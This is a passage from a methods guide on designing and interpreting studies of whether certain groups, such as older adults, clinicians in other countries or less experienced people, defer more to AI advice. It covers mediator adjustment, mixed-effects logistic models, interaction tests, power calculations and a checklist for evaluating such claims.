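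### Clinicians who work under different rules

In the study by Yu and colleagues, 107 radiologists came from companies that read scans remotely, and they saw each case once. The other 33 worked for a health system in Vietnam and read every case four times, at least two weeks apart. Yu and colleagues reasonably pooled the two groups to study radiologists in general, but a comparison of the Vietnamese radiologists with the others could not separate the effect of country from the effects of employer and procedure.

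Researchers can standardise a study's procedure across countries, but not the law. To estimate a law's effect, they can test clinicians in two countries before and after one of them changes its law. Suppose one country starts to require a written reason for overruling an AI, and a neighbouring country doesn't. If clinicians' harmful switch rate rises by 12 points in the first country and 2 in the second, the requirement probably accounts for about 10 points. This assumes that the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible if they had moved together for some years.

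### Adjusting for cognitive ability

Cognitive ability is a mediator, a route by which age could affect deference, rather than a rival explanation like recruitment. Ageing lowers some abilities, and lower ability may in turn increase deference. Many researchers would adjust an age comparison for cognitive ability almost automatically, but doing so removes the part of the effect of age that acts through ability.

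Suppose that weaker working memory raises older adults' harmful switch rate by 8 points, while greater knowledge and confidence lower it by 6. Older adults are then misled 2 points more often than younger adults. Adjusting only for working memory makes them appear to be misled 6 points less often, while adjusting only for knowledge and confidence makes them appear to be misled 8 points more often. All three figures are correct. The first is the overall difference between the age groups, and the other two are the differences that remain when the groups are matched on the adjusted factors.

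Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not always towards the null* that this kind of adjustment can enlarge or reverse an effect, although researchers often expect it to shrink the effect. In their simulated example, more education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points. The estimate rose to 13 points when they held smoking constant, because education also reduced smoking, and that reduction had offset most of education's other effects on risk.

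A care home that wants to know whether its residents need more protection than its staff should not adjust for cognitive ability, because residents will use the chatbot with whatever memory they have. A researcher who wants to know whether age matters apart from cognitive decline should adjust for cognitive ability, using raw test scores rather than an age-adjusted IQ. The researcher should also measure anything that could affect both ability and deference, such as education.

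Depending on the question, inexperience with AI can be part of the age difference being studied or a rival explanation for it. A care home opening this year will serve today's 80-year-olds, so their inexperience is part of the difference that matters. In a forecast of how people now aged 40 will behave at 80, inexperience is a rival explanation, because they will have used AI for decades by then.

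Odds ratios can also change after adjustment even when the added variable is equally common in both groups. Suppose half of each age group is unsure of its answers. Among unsure people, 50% of the younger and 75% of the older switch, and among sure people 10% and 25% do. The odds ratio is 3 in both cases, but when sure and unsure people are combined, the rates are 30% and 50% and the odds ratio is 2.3. Part of the increase in Tamura and colleagues' age effect, from 2.1 to 4.6 after adjustment, may therefore come from this property of odds ratios. Studies should report percentages as well as odds ratios.

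### A model of switching

Once researchers have chosen the groups, they need an analysis that uses every case in which the person and the AI first disagreed. A logistic regression does this by predicting the log-odds of switching, which is the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. In words:

log-odds of switching = baseline + group + advice correctness + group × advice correctness + person + case

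In symbols, for person i and case j:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁Gᵢ + β₂Cᵢⱼ + β₃GᵢCᵢⱼ + uᵢ + wⱼ

Here G is 1 for older adults and 0 for younger ones, and C is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong. The random effects u and w allow for some people switching more than others whatever the advice, and for some cases prompting more switching than others.

With this coding, β₁ compares the two groups when C is 0, so it shows whether wrong advice misleads older adults more often. β₃ shows whether the gap between the groups differs when the advice is right. A negative β₃ means older adults are worse at telling good advice from bad. The table gives two invented patterns, leaving out the random effects.

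| | Younger adults | Older adults, pattern A | Older adults, pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to wrong advice | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Switch to right advice | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| β₁ | | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| β₃ | | 0 | −0.48 |

Wrong advice misleads older adults equally often in both patterns. In pattern A, they switch more readily whether the advice is right or wrong, while in pattern B they switch more only when the advice is wrong. A study that reported only β₁ would miss this distinction, and one that reported only β₃ would find no problem in pattern A. The coding also matters because if researchers set C to 0 for right advice, β₁ becomes the gap in beneficial switching.

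*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared ways of presenting AI advice instead of groups of people, but one of its results closely resembles Pattern A. Participants followed 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice in one version, compared with 77% and 65% in another. In the second version, they followed the AI more often but were no better at telling when it was wrong.

The random effect for cases is easy to leave out, and doing so can produce false findings. The eardrum study had only three photographs with wrong advice. A model without that term doesn't account for how results would vary with other photographs, so recruiting more doctors makes differences look more certain even though they might disappear with three other photographs. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that the rate of false positives can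 rise towards 100% as the number of participants grows.

A comparison of groups should also let the gap between them vary from case to case, by adding a term vⱼGᵢ. For example, medical students might do well on one photograph just because their lecturer used a similar one last week. Yu and colleagues instead calculated standard errors that allow for similarities between answers from the same radiologist or about the same case.

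### Testing the difference directly

A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare the p-values. Suppose wrong advice lowers older adults' accuracy by 10 points (p = .03) and younger adults' by 8 points (p = .08). Older adults' drop is 2 points larger, with a 95% interval from about −11 to 15 points, so these results don't justify concluding that wrong advice harms older adults but not younger ones.

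*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this error as very common. In *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026) examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex or gender. Only 48 had tested the difference directly and found support for the claim. Another 111 had just compared significance within each sex, and in 18 the direct test contradicted the title. The error may be more or less common in studies of age or expertise, but there is no obvious reason for them to avoid it.

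### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between harmful switch rates of 25% and 35%, at the usual 5% significance level. If each person contributes one case, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For harmful switch rates of 0.25 and 0.35, the formula gives 326 people per group, and a slightly more precise version gives about 330. These rates only include people who first got the case right. If 75% of each group get it right at first, the researchers need to recruit about 440 people per group.

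Testing whether the age gap differs between two countries takes many more people than detecting the gap itself. Suppose older adults' rate is 10 points higher than younger adults' in one country and the same in the other. Detecting that difference takes about 650 people in each of the four groups (younger and older adults in each country), or 2,600 altogether, compared with 660 for the age gap alone. If the gaps differ by only 5 points, the study needs four times as many people, or about 10,400.

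According to *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025), detecting that a moderator completely removes an effect generally takes four times as many people as detecting the effect itself. Detecting that it only weakens the effect takes even more. With the same total sample, the estimate of the moderator's influence is less precise because it combines four uncertain averages instead of two, each based on half as many people.

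Detecting a reversal takes a smaller sample. If older adults' rate were 10 points higher in one country and 10 points lower in the other, about 160 people per cell would be enough.

Small studies of moderators also produce unreliable positive results. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis of replication projects in which 8 of 41 findings about interactions were replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other findings. If researchers test for 100 country differences and 20 are real, a study with 660 people would have about a 30% chance of detecting each real one, so it would find six. It would also find about four that aren't real, because 5% of the other 80 would be significant by chance. Four in ten of its positive results would therefore be false. A study with 2,600 people would find 16 real differences and the same number of false ones.

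Whether an age gap differs between countries can also depend on the scale. If wrong advice misleads 5% of younger and 15% of older adults in one country, and 45% and 55% in another, the gap is 10 percentage points in both. But the odds ratio is 3.4 in the first country and 1.5 in the second, so a logistic regression would show an interaction between age and country. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* cautions against interpreting an interaction that is smaller than both main effects, since it may only reflect how the scale relates to what it measures. Researchers should decide in advance whether to compare gaps in percentage points or odds.

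### Why repeated cases help less than they seem to

Asking each person about several cases is cheaper than recruiting more people, but answers from the same person aren't independent. Someone who gives in to the AI once will probably do so again. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this as the share of the variation in answers that comes from stable differences between people. If each person answers m cases, then:

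equivalent number of independent answers = total answers / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

In Tamura and colleagues' study, 130 people each answered two dilemmas, giving 260 answers. The ICC was 0.227, so these were equivalent to about 212 independent answers (260 / 1.227). The loss grows quickly with more cases per person. The table shows how the same ICC would affect detection of harmful switch rates of 25% and 35%.

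| Eligible cases per person | Equivalent independent answers | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 330 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 200 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 140 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 90 |
| Unlimited | 4.4 | 75 |

Going from one case per person to four reduces the required sample by 190 people per group, but going from 10 to 20 reduces it by only about 10. An intraclass correlation (ICC) estimated from moral dilemmas may not apply to medical questions, so researchers should estimate their own in a pilot study. Repeated cases are more useful for comparisons within a person, such as advice labelled as AI against advice labelled as human, because the person's general readiness to switch affects both.

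*Power contours* (2019) describes how to balance the cost of recruiting more people against the cost of running more cases. If recruiting one more person costs as much as running ten more cases, the cheapest design here has about six eligible cases per person and 120 people per group. When everyone sees the same cases, the number of cases also limits power, no matter how many people take part. One way around this is to write 60 cases and show each person a random dozen.

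Tamura and colleagues estimated that the smallest odds ratio they could reliably detect was about 3.45, which they describe as close to a medium effect. An odds ratio of 3.45 would raise a rate of 25% to 53%. The reversal rates of 23% and 39% in the switch dilemma imply an odds ratio of only about 2.1.

Their threshold may be too pessimistic. It seems to come from treating the 212 answers as 106 people with one answer each, although the correction had already allowed for people answering twice. A rough calculation with all 212 answers and the students' actual reversal rate gives a threshold of about 2.2.

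The study was too small on either figure. The difference between 25% and 35% would matter to most care homes, yet it is an odds ratio of only 1.6. This comparison follows *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, which advises judging a study's power by the smallest effect that would matter, chosen in advance, and never by the effect the study found.

### A checklist for claims that one group defers more

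Medical researchers can use an instrument called ICEMAN to judge claims that a treatment works better in some patients than others. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* lists its questions, which include whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supports it, and whether a direct test makes chance an unlikely explanation. Claims that some groups defer to AI advice more than others need some further questions.

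1. Did both groups do the same task, with the same cases, setting and adviser? If not, the gap may have nothing to do with the people.
2. Did people answer before they saw the advice, and was some of it wrong? Without both, there is no harmful switch rate to compare.
3. How accurate was each group alone on the cases with wrong advice? If one group was close to guessing, suspect a floor effect.
4. Is there a confidence interval for the difference between the groups? A significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't count.
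5. Did the researchers predict the direction before they collected the data? An age gap that turned up after they had also tried gender, education and personality is probably chance.
6. How many people were in each group, and how many different cases had wrong advice? Be suspicious of a firm conclusion from 20 people per group or from three cases.
7. What else differs between the groups? For age, look first at experience with AI, education and recruitment. For seniority, look at age and measured skill. For country, look at law, training and translation.
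8. What did the researchers adjust for? If the list includes memory, confidence or anything else that age or training may change, find the unadjusted figure too.
9. Does the same gap appear when the advice comes from a person? If it does, the group takes more advice in general.
10. If the claim rests on a questionnaire, did the researchers test its measurement invariance? Even if they did, trust ratings are weak evidence of what people do.
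11. If the claim is that the groups don't differ, could the study have detected the smallest gap that would change a decision? A non-significant result from 130 people can't rule out a 10-point gap.
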